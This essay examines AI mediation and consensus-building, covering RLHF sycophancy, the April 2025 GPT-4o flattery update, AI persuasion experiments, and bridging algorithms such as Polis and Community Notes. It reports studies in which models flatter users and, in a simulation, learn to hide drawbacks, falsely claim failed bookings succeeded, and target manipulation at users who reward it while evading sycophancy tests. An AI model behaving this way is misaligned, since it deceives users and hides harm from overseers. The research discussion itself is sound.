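Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. Researchers usually attribute it to human ratings. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed a large set of Anthropic's preference data, in which people had picked the better of two replies. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people picked, and people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

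Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias of this kind grows. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, and half of a model's draft replies agree with it while half correct it. Raters compare one of each and pick the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time. A reward model of the kind used in the Habermas Machine turns those odds of 1.5 to 1 into a score gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Training then reweights the drafts:

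new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the score and β is how strongly the developer optimises for it. If all agreeing drafts have one score and all correcting drafts another, the odds of agreeing become 1.5^β. At β = 1, the model agrees with the mistake 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. At β = 5 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and at β = 10, 98 per cent, though no rater wanted a model that nearly always agrees.

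The same arithmetic can also favour the truth, because the reward depends on how strongly raters prefer a reply as well as how often. For example, raters might compare ten pairs of replies, picking the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs and the correction 99 per cent of the time in the tenth. In log-odds, the nine mild preferences add up to about 3.6 for agreeing and the one strong preference is about 4.6 for correction, so the average reward favours correction. And if a model already gives its own answer a high probability and rarely produces an agreeing draft, there is almost no agreement to amplify.

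Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches made the system more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, so ratings teach flattery on only a minority of questions.

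A rater may reward agreement with a mistake because the reply seems kinder or because the rater shares the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They haven't tested this, but it matters for mediation, where participants like Asha rate statements that the system wrote from their own opinions. Their proposed remedy, a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, is little help in mediation because somebody has to decide which beliefs are false. That is feasible for trivia questions but much harder for whether drivers ought to pay.

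### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, reached all users on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

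OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the fuller account, OpenAI is more cautious, calling its diagnosis an early assessment and saying that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings.

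OpenAI went ahead with the launch because standard evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks and relied on its metrics. These included thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured much the same thing as the new reward. If flattery raises a reward, it will also raise scores on any test that relies on the same kind of approval. A mediator that scores well on endorsement in both training and a trial has the same gap in its evidence.

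### How sycophantic are current systems?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on thousands of requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models affirmed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

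Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were about 25 per cent surer that they had been right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Across the experiments, people also rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted the sycophantic models more. In further tests, neither the tone of the reply (warm or neutral) nor whether people thought it came from a human or an AI significantly changed these effects on judgement.

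If an AI mediator flatters Asha and Brian separately, they become harder to reconcile. Both still rate it highly, so its score for agreement rises while the dispute gets worse.

People don't seem to reward ever more flattery, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy first, two to be agreeable to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. When simulated users pushed back on factual questions, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent and the most agreeable version 8.7 per cent. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the two agreeable versions no better than the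 ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one benchmark. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed small differences. Still, training on satisfaction may do more harm by discouraging frankness than by encouraging extra flattery.

All these figures depend on what counts as sycophancy. A system that agrees with a correct claim is not sycophantic, and neither is a mediator that includes Brian's worry about tradespeople in its draft because Brian raised it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement. Its automated grader first decides whether the user's claim is sound, false, contested or a matter of values or personal experience, and then whether the reply challenged a claim that should have been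 challenged. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92 per cent of the examples they labelled.

By this measure, the case against human ratings looks weaker. In three collections of human choices between replies, people only slightly preferred the more validating reply. They chose it more often than the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate. Where it wasn't, the preference depended on who was rating and how. When users made an unsound moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for whichever reply they like, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A developer who collects ratings for a mediator therefore has some control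 over how much they favor flattery.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from telling a model who it is talking to. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversation history from a different person also raised it, while a long stretch of impersonal text slightly lowered it. This is a problem for mediation because a mediator needs to know what people think in order to represent them, and that knowledge also makes flattery easy.

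*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) places even less of the blame for sycophancy on human raters. The researchers tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After the models had learned to follow instructions from example answers, but before they were trained on human preferences, every sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its level after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest late increases came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent.

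These results conflict less than the titles suggest. If ratings favour agreement on a third of questions and correction on the rest, as Shapira and colleagues found, then training on them could easily raise one benchmark and lower another. The models Yang and colleagues tested are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none was trained on live user feedback, as GPT-4o was. I take the two papers to mean that a developer can't eliminate flattery just by correcting the ratings, because a mediator built on an ordinary language model starts out with a lot of it.

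### Telling a model to please

The goal a developer gives a model in its instructions has a large effect even without further training. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 30,000 multiple-choice questions under two sets of instructions. One made accuracy the highest priority, even if that meant disagreeing with the user. The other told the model to "make the user feel satisfied, understood, and agreed with". The researchers combined these instructions with four kinds of user pressure, such as insults, threats to stop using the model, or a demand that it ignore outside facts, to make 32 versions of the prompt.

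The instruction to please lowered accuracy in all six models. Averaged over the kinds of pressure, it cut the odds of a right answer by about a third in Qwen3-Max and by a factor of about 50 in GPT-5. If a model would otherwise get 90 per cent of the questions right, the first cut would lower that to 85 per cent and the second to about 15 per cent. In a second test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and all six models gave that answer more often under the instruction to please, though for Qwen3-Max the difference could be due to chance.

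The experiment varies instructions, not rewards, so it doesn't show what training for agreement would do. It also uses questions with known answers, unlike most political disputes. The second instruction was to make users feel both understood and agreed with. An and colleagues treated these as one aim, but a mediator that aims at mutual understanding would have to separate them.

### Saying less

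Flattery is harder when several people with different views must endorse one text. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that if the Habermas Machine worked with much larger groups and still optimised for endorsement, it might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Its statements for groups of five were informative, but the researchers see no guarantee that statements for larger groups would be.

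A rough calculation shows why group size matters. Suppose there are 20 specific proposals for the road charge, and each person has a 70 per cent chance of accepting any one of them. In a group of five, the chance that everyone accepts a particular proposal is 0.7^5, or 17 per cent, so about three proposals will typically suit everyone. In a group of ten there is probably none, and in a group of fifty there is almost certainly none. Suppose there is also a truism that 95 per cent of people accept. In a group of five, a specific proposal that suits everyone will get at least as much support as the truism. In a group of a thousand, every specific proposal has about 70 per cent support, so the truism, with 95 per cent, beats them all. Real opinions come in clusters, so the chance of unanimous acceptance would fall less steeply as the group grew, but it would still fall.

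The way a system combines opinions can delay the problem. Say three members of a group rate "introduce the charge" at 9 and two rate it at 2, while all five rate the truism at 8. The truism has the higher average rating, 8 to 6.2, but the charge would win an election based on rankings, like the Habermas Machine's, by three votes to two. Rankings therefore protect a specific statement as long as a majority backs it, at the expense of the minority. But if the group splits evenly between four schemes and everyone's second choice is the truism, the truism beats each scheme by three to one. Larger and more varied groups are more likely to split like this.

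The vague statements from HABERMOLT, a website where AI agents deliberate for absent users, suggest this happens in practice. But that evidence comes from agents and AI judges, and the team didn't vary group size, so it can't show that size caused the vagueness. A direct test would be to put the same question to groups of five, fifty and five hundred, then ask outsiders what policy each statement commits the group to.

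Blandness is also hard to detect at that scale. Tessler and colleagues point out that people already struggle to check a statement that claims to combine a thousand opinions, or even to tell whether the system made some of them up. Someone who can't read all thousand can't know whether a more specific statement was available. Tessler and colleagues' layered design, which merges small groups' statements step by step, would let people see where specific content was lost. But it might not prevent the loss, because each merger would again favour whatever the most people can endorse.

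Vague wording can also damage understanding. If Asha and Brian both endorse "a fair charge", she may be thinking of £15 for every vehicle and he of £2 with exemptions for work vans. Each sees that the other endorsed the same words and concludes that they agree. Perceived agreement goes up, but each understands the other's view less well than if they had never read the statement.

### Changing the reader's mind

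*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of AI persuasion, in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, in which the model tried to persuade them of it. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, the average increase in agreement was 9.4 points, and it was 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed.

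GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. The researchers' figures imply that the messages still moved readers by about 7 points, which is relevant to a mediator that writes short statements. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

To train for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, to predict how much a reply would change the participant's belief. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. The Habermas Machine also uses a reward model to pick from many drafts, but its model predicts which statement people will prefer.

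The method made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The method added only about 0.6 points in the leading commercial models, possibly because their drafts were too similar to give the reward model much choice. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect. Giving models the participant's characteristics and opinions added less than half a point on average. Personal information therefore seems to increase flattery much more than persuasion, although the two studies use different scales.

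Information increased persuasion the most. Instructions to argue with facts and evidence made the models 27 per cent more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade, and the conversations with the most checkable claims tended to be the most persuasive. But many of the extra claims were wrong: 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Selection by the reward model also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in the open-source models. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and almost 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average conversation.

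The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. This suggests that a developer could remove a mediator's errors without losing much of its persuasive effect, but also that fact-checking it wouldn't stop it from changing people's minds.

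Suppose Brian's view is at 20 out of 100 and the group's statement is at 50. The average conversation moved people who disagreed by 15 points, which would close half of his gap. The most persuasive combination moved them by an estimated 26.5 points, which would close nearly all of it. A system that persuasive could raise agreement by changing Brian's view instead of the statement. The study used models from May 2025 or earlier, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found AI more persuasive than human experts. However, participants were paid, and few people may otherwise choose to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

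### Does rewarding approval produce persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade and rewarded them directly for changing people's beliefs. A mediator trained for agreement is not told to persuade, but it may learn to anyway if persuasion earns approval.

The best-known demonstration that a system can raise agreement without finding common ground is a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then gave the chatbot better ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful option far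 more often, even though the training didn't directly reward changing their decisions. In another setting, a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had worked or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

The model also learned which users to mislead. When only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, it identified them from hints in their background and behaved well with everyone else, so the harm would barely show in an average over all users. Filtering the training data with another AI model reduced the harm in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for sycophancy often found nothing unusual.

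The GPT-4o update five months later confirmed part of the warning, since thumbs-up data from real people probably helped make a model more sycophantic, but it didn't confirm the part about persuasion. Williams and colleagues concede that their smoking scenario was unrealistic, and they wrote the simulated users so that bad advice would be rewarded. The simulation shows that a training method will find a way to raise reward by influencing the user's choices if one exists. It doesn't show how often one exists with real users.

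Evidence from human studies is mixed. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often participants changed their opinions after talking to the flattering, ordinary or accuracy-first versions. That makes sense if a system can flatter people without changing their opinions. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did change, but by becoming more confident in what they already believed. Neither study trained a system to increase agreement between people who disagree, where moving someone towards the other side would be rewarded.

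The 9-point effects and the loss of accuracy should not be applied to a system like the Habermas Machine, which has no assigned side to argue for and writes short statements instead of holding a conversation. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues does apply, because it covers any feature of a draft, not only sycophancy. With light optimisation, training for endorsement makes statements more persuasive if the drafts that change readers' minds also tend to get higher scores, and less persuasive if they tend to get lower ones. Either is possible, since people may like a statement that has just convinced them, or they may resent being pushed and prefer one that repeats what they wrote.

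DeepMind has published its deliberation data, but participants compared several draft statements together and gave their new position only after the session, so the data can't show which draft changed a person's position. A better experiment would show each person one randomly chosen draft, record their position immediately before and after, and check whether a reward model trained on endorsement gives higher scores to the drafts that changed people's minds.

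## When is agreement worth having, and when has it been manufactured?

Agreement is worth having when a group has to act together and its members know what they are accepting and could refuse it. It is manufactured when the process would have produced it regardless of the proposal's merits. Both kinds can earn the same endorsement score, so telling them apart takes evidence about how the agreement was reached. Some systems reward only approval from people who usually disagree. This stops a system from gaining by pleasing only one side, but bland or persuasive text can still win over both.

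### What agreement is good for

The council has to decide whether to charge drivers. Asha and Brian could understand each other perfectly and the council could still have no policy. It could hold a vote, but a charge that half the city resents is hard to enforce and easy to repeal. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should support democratic deliberation. They cite research suggesting that people more readily accept even outcomes they dislike when they think the process was fair and inclusive.

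People can also agree on a text without agreeing on much else. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about a UNESCO meeting on human rights in the 1940s, where someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed on condition that nobody asked them why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements" and thinks that courts and legislatures couldn't work without them. They can break down when something happens that the text doesn't cover, as when the council spends the money on roads instead of buses, but until then they let people act without settling their other disagreements.

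The best argument for agreement as a target is that people sometimes already agree without knowing it. If Asha and Brian both support the charge at 8 out of 10, and each thinks the other is at 2, a mediator only has to show them the real numbers, without persuading either of them. Enríquez and colleagues report that partisans systematically overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and that in one experiment, accurate charts of what people thought increased both consensus across parties and willingness to act together. The increase in consensus suggests that some people also changed their own positions, perhaps because they had been following what they wrongly took to be their side's view.

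### Approval from people who usually disagree

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) use "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. They say the aim is not to make everyone believe the same things. One of their examples is a system that corrects people's beliefs about each other without changing their own opinions.

Understanding and trust are hard to observe, so working systems mostly measure "diverse approval" instead. An item scores well if people who normally disagree with each other approve of it. Ovadya and Thorburn think this signal is promising but incomplete, and note that people can approve of something without agreeing with it. The score therefore measures a kind of endorsement, although the stated goal is close to mutual understanding. Different measures can also conflict. In one study Ovadya and Thorburn cite, an intervention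 made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of violence against it.

Polis, an online consultation tool that became well known through its use in Taiwan, is one of the oldest bridging systems. Participants see short statements one at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. The software sorts them into two to five groups by how they vote, and then looks for statements that every group supports. According to The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, it estimates each group's support as

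(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

and multiplies the groups' results together. Suppose 80 drivers and 20 cyclists vote on two statements. The first wins 78 drivers and 2 cyclists, so 80 per cent of people agree with it, but its score is only 0.96 × 0.14, or 0.13. The second wins 56 drivers and 14 cyclists. That is 70 per cent of people, but the score is 0.70 × 0.68, or 0.47. A small group that is united against a statement can therefore keep it off the list of common ground.

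The choice of formula can change which statement counts as common ground. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its support in the least supportive group. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, compare the two rules for a group of 70 and a group of 30, with 60 people approving in total. Remesh gives the highest score to a statement with 60 per cent support in each group. Polis gives that statement 0.36, but gives 0.43 to one approved by all 30 people in the smaller group and only 30 in the larger. The statement Polis ranks highest can therefore be one that most of the larger group doesn't approve.

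Blair and colleagues mainly object that both platforms divide people only once. Drivers and cyclists may be the wrong groups if the real split is between people who can afford the charge and people who can't. To score a statement, Blair and colleagues' alternative treats every other statement as a possible dividing line, checks how well the first statement does on both sides of each line, and averages the results. In their tests, this was also much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method.

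### How Community Notes chooses

Community Notes lets users of X attach short explanations to misleading posts. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows the note to everyone only if its score is high enough. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring rule, which predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

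r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is how generous raters are in general, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The product f_u × f_n is the part of the rating that comes from the rater and the note leaning the same way. The remainder is i_n, the note's helpfulness. The algorithm estimates these values from past ratings without asking raters about their politics, though in practice f_u corresponds closely to whether a rater is on the left or right. X's basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

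Suppose each rater's general generosity is 0.2 and each rater leans fully one way (f_u = 1) or the other (f_u = −1). One note is rated "helpful" by 80 raters on one side and "not helpful" by 20 on the other. Its average rating is 0.8, but the formula gives it a lean of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.3, so the note stays hidden. A second note is rated "helpful" by 70 per cent of each side. Its average is only 0.7, but it has no lean and a helpfulness of 0.5, so X shows it. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.

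This rule prevents some easy ways of getting agreement. Flattering one side doesn't work, however large that side is. Nor does telling each side something different, because everyone rates the same text.

A note can still win agreement by being vague. Li and colleagues expected AI writers to drift towards an "optimally inoffensive" style, and Ovadya and Thorburn point out that cat pictures win diverse approval too. A prejudice that left and right share might also win it. Notes can also win agreement through persuasion, because people rate a note after reading it. A note that misleads both sides equally well looks the same in the ratings as one that informs them, a problem Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking".

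The rule also gives a lot of power to people who withhold approval. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. Even when all the raters were honest, it left more than 40 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished in every realistic scenario. When about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, it published only unhelpful notes. These are simulations, and real saboteurs may be less diligent, but the results show that a rule that makes approval hard to fake can also keep helpful notes from being published.

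### What happened when AI began writing the notes

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025, but humans still do all the rating. This makes it the largest live test of what happens when AI systems compete for approval from human raters on both sides of a political divide.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes an AI writer that Li and Bakker ran from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters on the left, centre and right all gave the AI notes higher ratings on average. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smaller on the right. Raters' tags suggest that they found the AI's language more neutral and its sources better.

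Yet X showed only 13 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. Their AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 compared with 0.18).

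By June 2026, X's own Community Notes team had built the most prolific AI note writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it wrote 41 per cent of all notes proposed that month and 52 per cent of those X showed, while using only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings.

Like the Habermas Machine, the system drafts several texts, predicts what people will think of them and submits the most promising. One of its two writing models learned from notes that people had found helpful. Another model picks the best of up to three drafts, and a third rejects notes that it expects people to rate poorly. If a note's first few ratings look bad, the system deletes it. X also lets AI writers with better records post more, which puts developers under pressure to win good ratings even if they never train on them. A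 writer with a net success rate of 10 per cent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent can submit 500.

This could be good news, since notes that both sides find helpful may well be better. The system also checks its sources, and for posts with pictures or video it compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages it cites. But Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, speed and views. They don't report an independent check of whether the notes were true, which would help detect helpfulness hacking. OpenAI left a similar gap when it judged its April 2025 update to GPT-4o largely by measures of approval.

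Human objections still seem to improve the notes. In February 2026 X introduced a format in which its model Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Feedback made them more helpful, and suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim helped most. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

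### Where the phrase comes from

The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote about the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He had worked on propaganda for the US Army during the First World War. He argued that people act on pictures in their heads because most of the world is out of their sight, so whoever supplies the pictures can steer public opinion. He thought that psychology and modern communications had made an old political art much more systematic.

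Lippmann also analysed the use of vague wording in a 1916 campaign speech by the presidential candidate Charles Evans Hughes. Hughes had to hold together Republicans who had fought each other four years earlier, and he managed it with phrases that each faction could interpret in its own way. A model that optimises for endorsement across a divided group has a similar incentive to be vague.

Lippmann hoped that independent experts would supply officials with better facts. Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, was more positive about manufacturing consent. In his 1947 essay "The Engineering of Consent", he treated it as a normal part of democracy, since anyone is free to persuade.

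In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky turned the phrase into an accusation against the American news media. They described five filters that news must pass through: the interests of owners and of advertisers, reliance on official sources, organised complaints, and anticommunism. Stories that suit powerful institutions get through more easily without anyone having to give orders, and journalists who sincerely believe in those stories do well.

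To support this, they compared how major American outlets covered similar events. The murder of one priest in communist Poland received more coverage than the murders of a hundred religious victims in Latin American countries allied with the United States. Critics have long objected that the two authors chose the comparisons themselves and that the theory explains little about how audiences react. Still, the idea of selection without a plan applies well to AI. A reward model has no intentions, but it filters what people get to read.

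### Telling consent from its imitation

The most direct test is to have the same system argue each side to a different random group. Suppose it persuades 60 per cent of one group to support the road charge and 60 per cent of the other to oppose it. Then the merits of the charge had little to do with either result. If it persuades 60 per cent to support the charge and only 20 per cent to oppose it, something about the charge or the audience made a difference. This might be a shared prejudice, so passing the test doesn't prove that the agreement is sound.

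The Habermas Machine isn't assigned a side that researchers could reverse, but they could run a similar test. They could take two drafts with equal predicted endorsement, one leaning for the charge and one against, and give each to a random half of the groups. If each half endorsed its draft and moved towards it, people's views would depend on which draft they were given. The virtual citizens' assembly is somewhat reassuring because arbitrary steering wouldn't have moved separate groups the same way, though a consistent bias could have.

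The reversal test gives the wrong answer about elections. A good election is valuable because it gets the losers to accept the result whichever side wins. The same is true of a coin toss that both sides agreed to. So the test applies to people's belief that a proposal is good, not to their willingness to accept a decision.

A second check is whether people knew what they were accepting. Asha and Brian could both endorse "a fair charge" with very different charges in mind. Before they endorse anything, a mediator could ask each of them what a plumber would pay under the statement. This would take little effort and catch a lot of vagueness. Asking about every detail would be too strict, though, since people reasonably leave minor details to others.

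People must also be able to refuse, and their refusal must be able to change the outcome. Community Notes does well on this test because most notes fail. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3 per cent of the notes submitted up to January 2025 ever achieved "helpful" status. The Habermas Machine does worse, because members can criticise a statement and rate it badly, but the election always produces a winner.

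People's silence is weak evidence that they agree. No human proposed a note on 42 per cent of the posts where X showed one in June 2026. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need for another. Some surely did, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because an AI usually writes one first.

A final test is whether the agreement lasts. Agreement that fades within days was probably never worth much, but lasting agreement can still be manufactured. In the persuasion experiments, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. People also change their minds later for good reasons, such as seeing how the charge affects traffic.

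The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a better question in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which is whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Researchers could test this for an AI mediator by telling Brian that the system wrote 16 drafts and showed him this one because it predicted that he and the others would like it, and then asking him again. Some people would withdraw their agreement simply because they dislike AI, so the experiment would need a comparison group that learns the same facts about a draft picked at random.

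### Does it matter who wrote the words?

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written, as Polis does, from AI that generates consensus statements, as the Habermas Machine does. They favour the first because it shows people what they already shared, while the second risks deliberating for them. They also warn that a system could manufacture consensus through persuasion, and that people would then miss the civic learning that makes agreement valuable.

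The line between worthwhile and manufactured agreement is much less clear once a system chooses what people see. Nobody reads everything in a large Polis conversation. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 of them and found that participants had access to less than half of the statements. The organisers write the opening statements and decide which later ones to let in.

The software then picks which statement each person sees next. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists factors that raise a statement's priority, including how likely it is to foster consensus, how new it is, and how well it predicts which group someone belongs to. Another page, *Semi Randomly*, adds that people see a statement more often if it is divisive and less often if others have skipped it.

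These choices affect which statements Polis presents as consensus. Two statements can have the agreement of everyone who saw them and still score differently. If three people in each of two groups have voted on the first, its score is (4/5)², or 0.64. If 30 people in each group have voted on the second, its score is (31/32)², or 0.94. As far as anyone knows, they are equally popular, but the second ranks far higher because the software showed it to more people. Caution about small samples is sensible, but it means Polis can create apparent consensus by showing some statements more often than others. Gelauff also found that the votes Polis publishes aren't enough to reproduce its final groups, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

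Generating text can also come very close to discovering agreement. If a model writes a thousand statements about the charge and the public votes on all of them, the votes reveal real agreement, even though no human wrote the statements. Sometimes nobody in the group has written the useful sentence. Asha wants a charge, Brian wants to protect plumbers, and an exemption for work vans might occur to neither of them.

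Who wrote a statement still affects what a mediator can honestly tell people about it. If Brian wrote a sentence and Asha independently agreed with it, the mediator can say that they already shared the view. If a model wrote the sentence and both approved it after reading, the mediator can say only that they now accept the model's proposal. They may have held the same view all along, but their approval doesn't prove it. A system that selects heavily among statements should also disclose what it left out, whoever wrote them.

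### The case against convergence

Some critics think that seeking agreement is the wrong project. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, make this case in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same beliefs and values. They see society as a patchwork of communities that will go on disagreeing but are held together by practical arrangements such as traffic laws, courts and habits of compromise.

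This seems to describe most functioning cities accurately. Brian doesn't have to agree with the charge as long as he pays it and can vote against the council next time. Leibo and colleagues also accept that better information can settle some disputes, so they don't oppose all persuasion.

But their standard is too low for a mediator. They point out that a society can function while many people only behave as if they agree, because of coercion, self-interest or inertia. An AI system rewarded for keeping the peace could succeed by making people resigned. Any test for manufactured consent that is worth applying to agreement should therefore be applied to acquiescence too.

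The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that every consensus leaves somebody out. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard over policy but accept each other's right to fight, and she calls this agonism. She would probably say that a machine that writes "we believe" on behalf of a divided group hides the people who lost. In later work she argued that when mainstream parties agree too much, voters who want a real alternative turn to the far right.

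Even Mouffe's theory requires some agreement. The adversaries she describes share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean, which she calls a "conflictual consensus". She also gives little help to a council that has to make a decision by a deadline.

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer tried to find a middle position in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006) by proposing meta-consensus, or agreement about the terms of a dispute, as the goal. It can concern values, beliefs or options. Asha stays at 8 and Brian at 2, but both accept that clean air and a plumber's livelihood are legitimate concerns, that the traffic forecasts are credible enough to argue about, and that the real choices are no charge, a charge with exemptions and a full charge.

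Agreement about how the options are arranged can stop whoever sets the order of the votes from choosing the winner. Suppose Asha prefers the full charge, then exemptions, then no charge. Brian prefers no charge, then the full charge, then exemptions, because he thinks exemptions are the worst kind of bureaucracy. A third resident, Carla, prefers exemptions, then no charge, then the full charge. The full charge now beats exemptions by two votes to one, exemptions beat no charge, and no charge beats the full charge, so the winner depends on the order of the votes. If all three see the options as points on a line from no charge to full charge, with exemptions in the middle, nobody ranks exemptions last. Brian then ranks exemptions second, and they beat both alternatives whatever the order of the votes.

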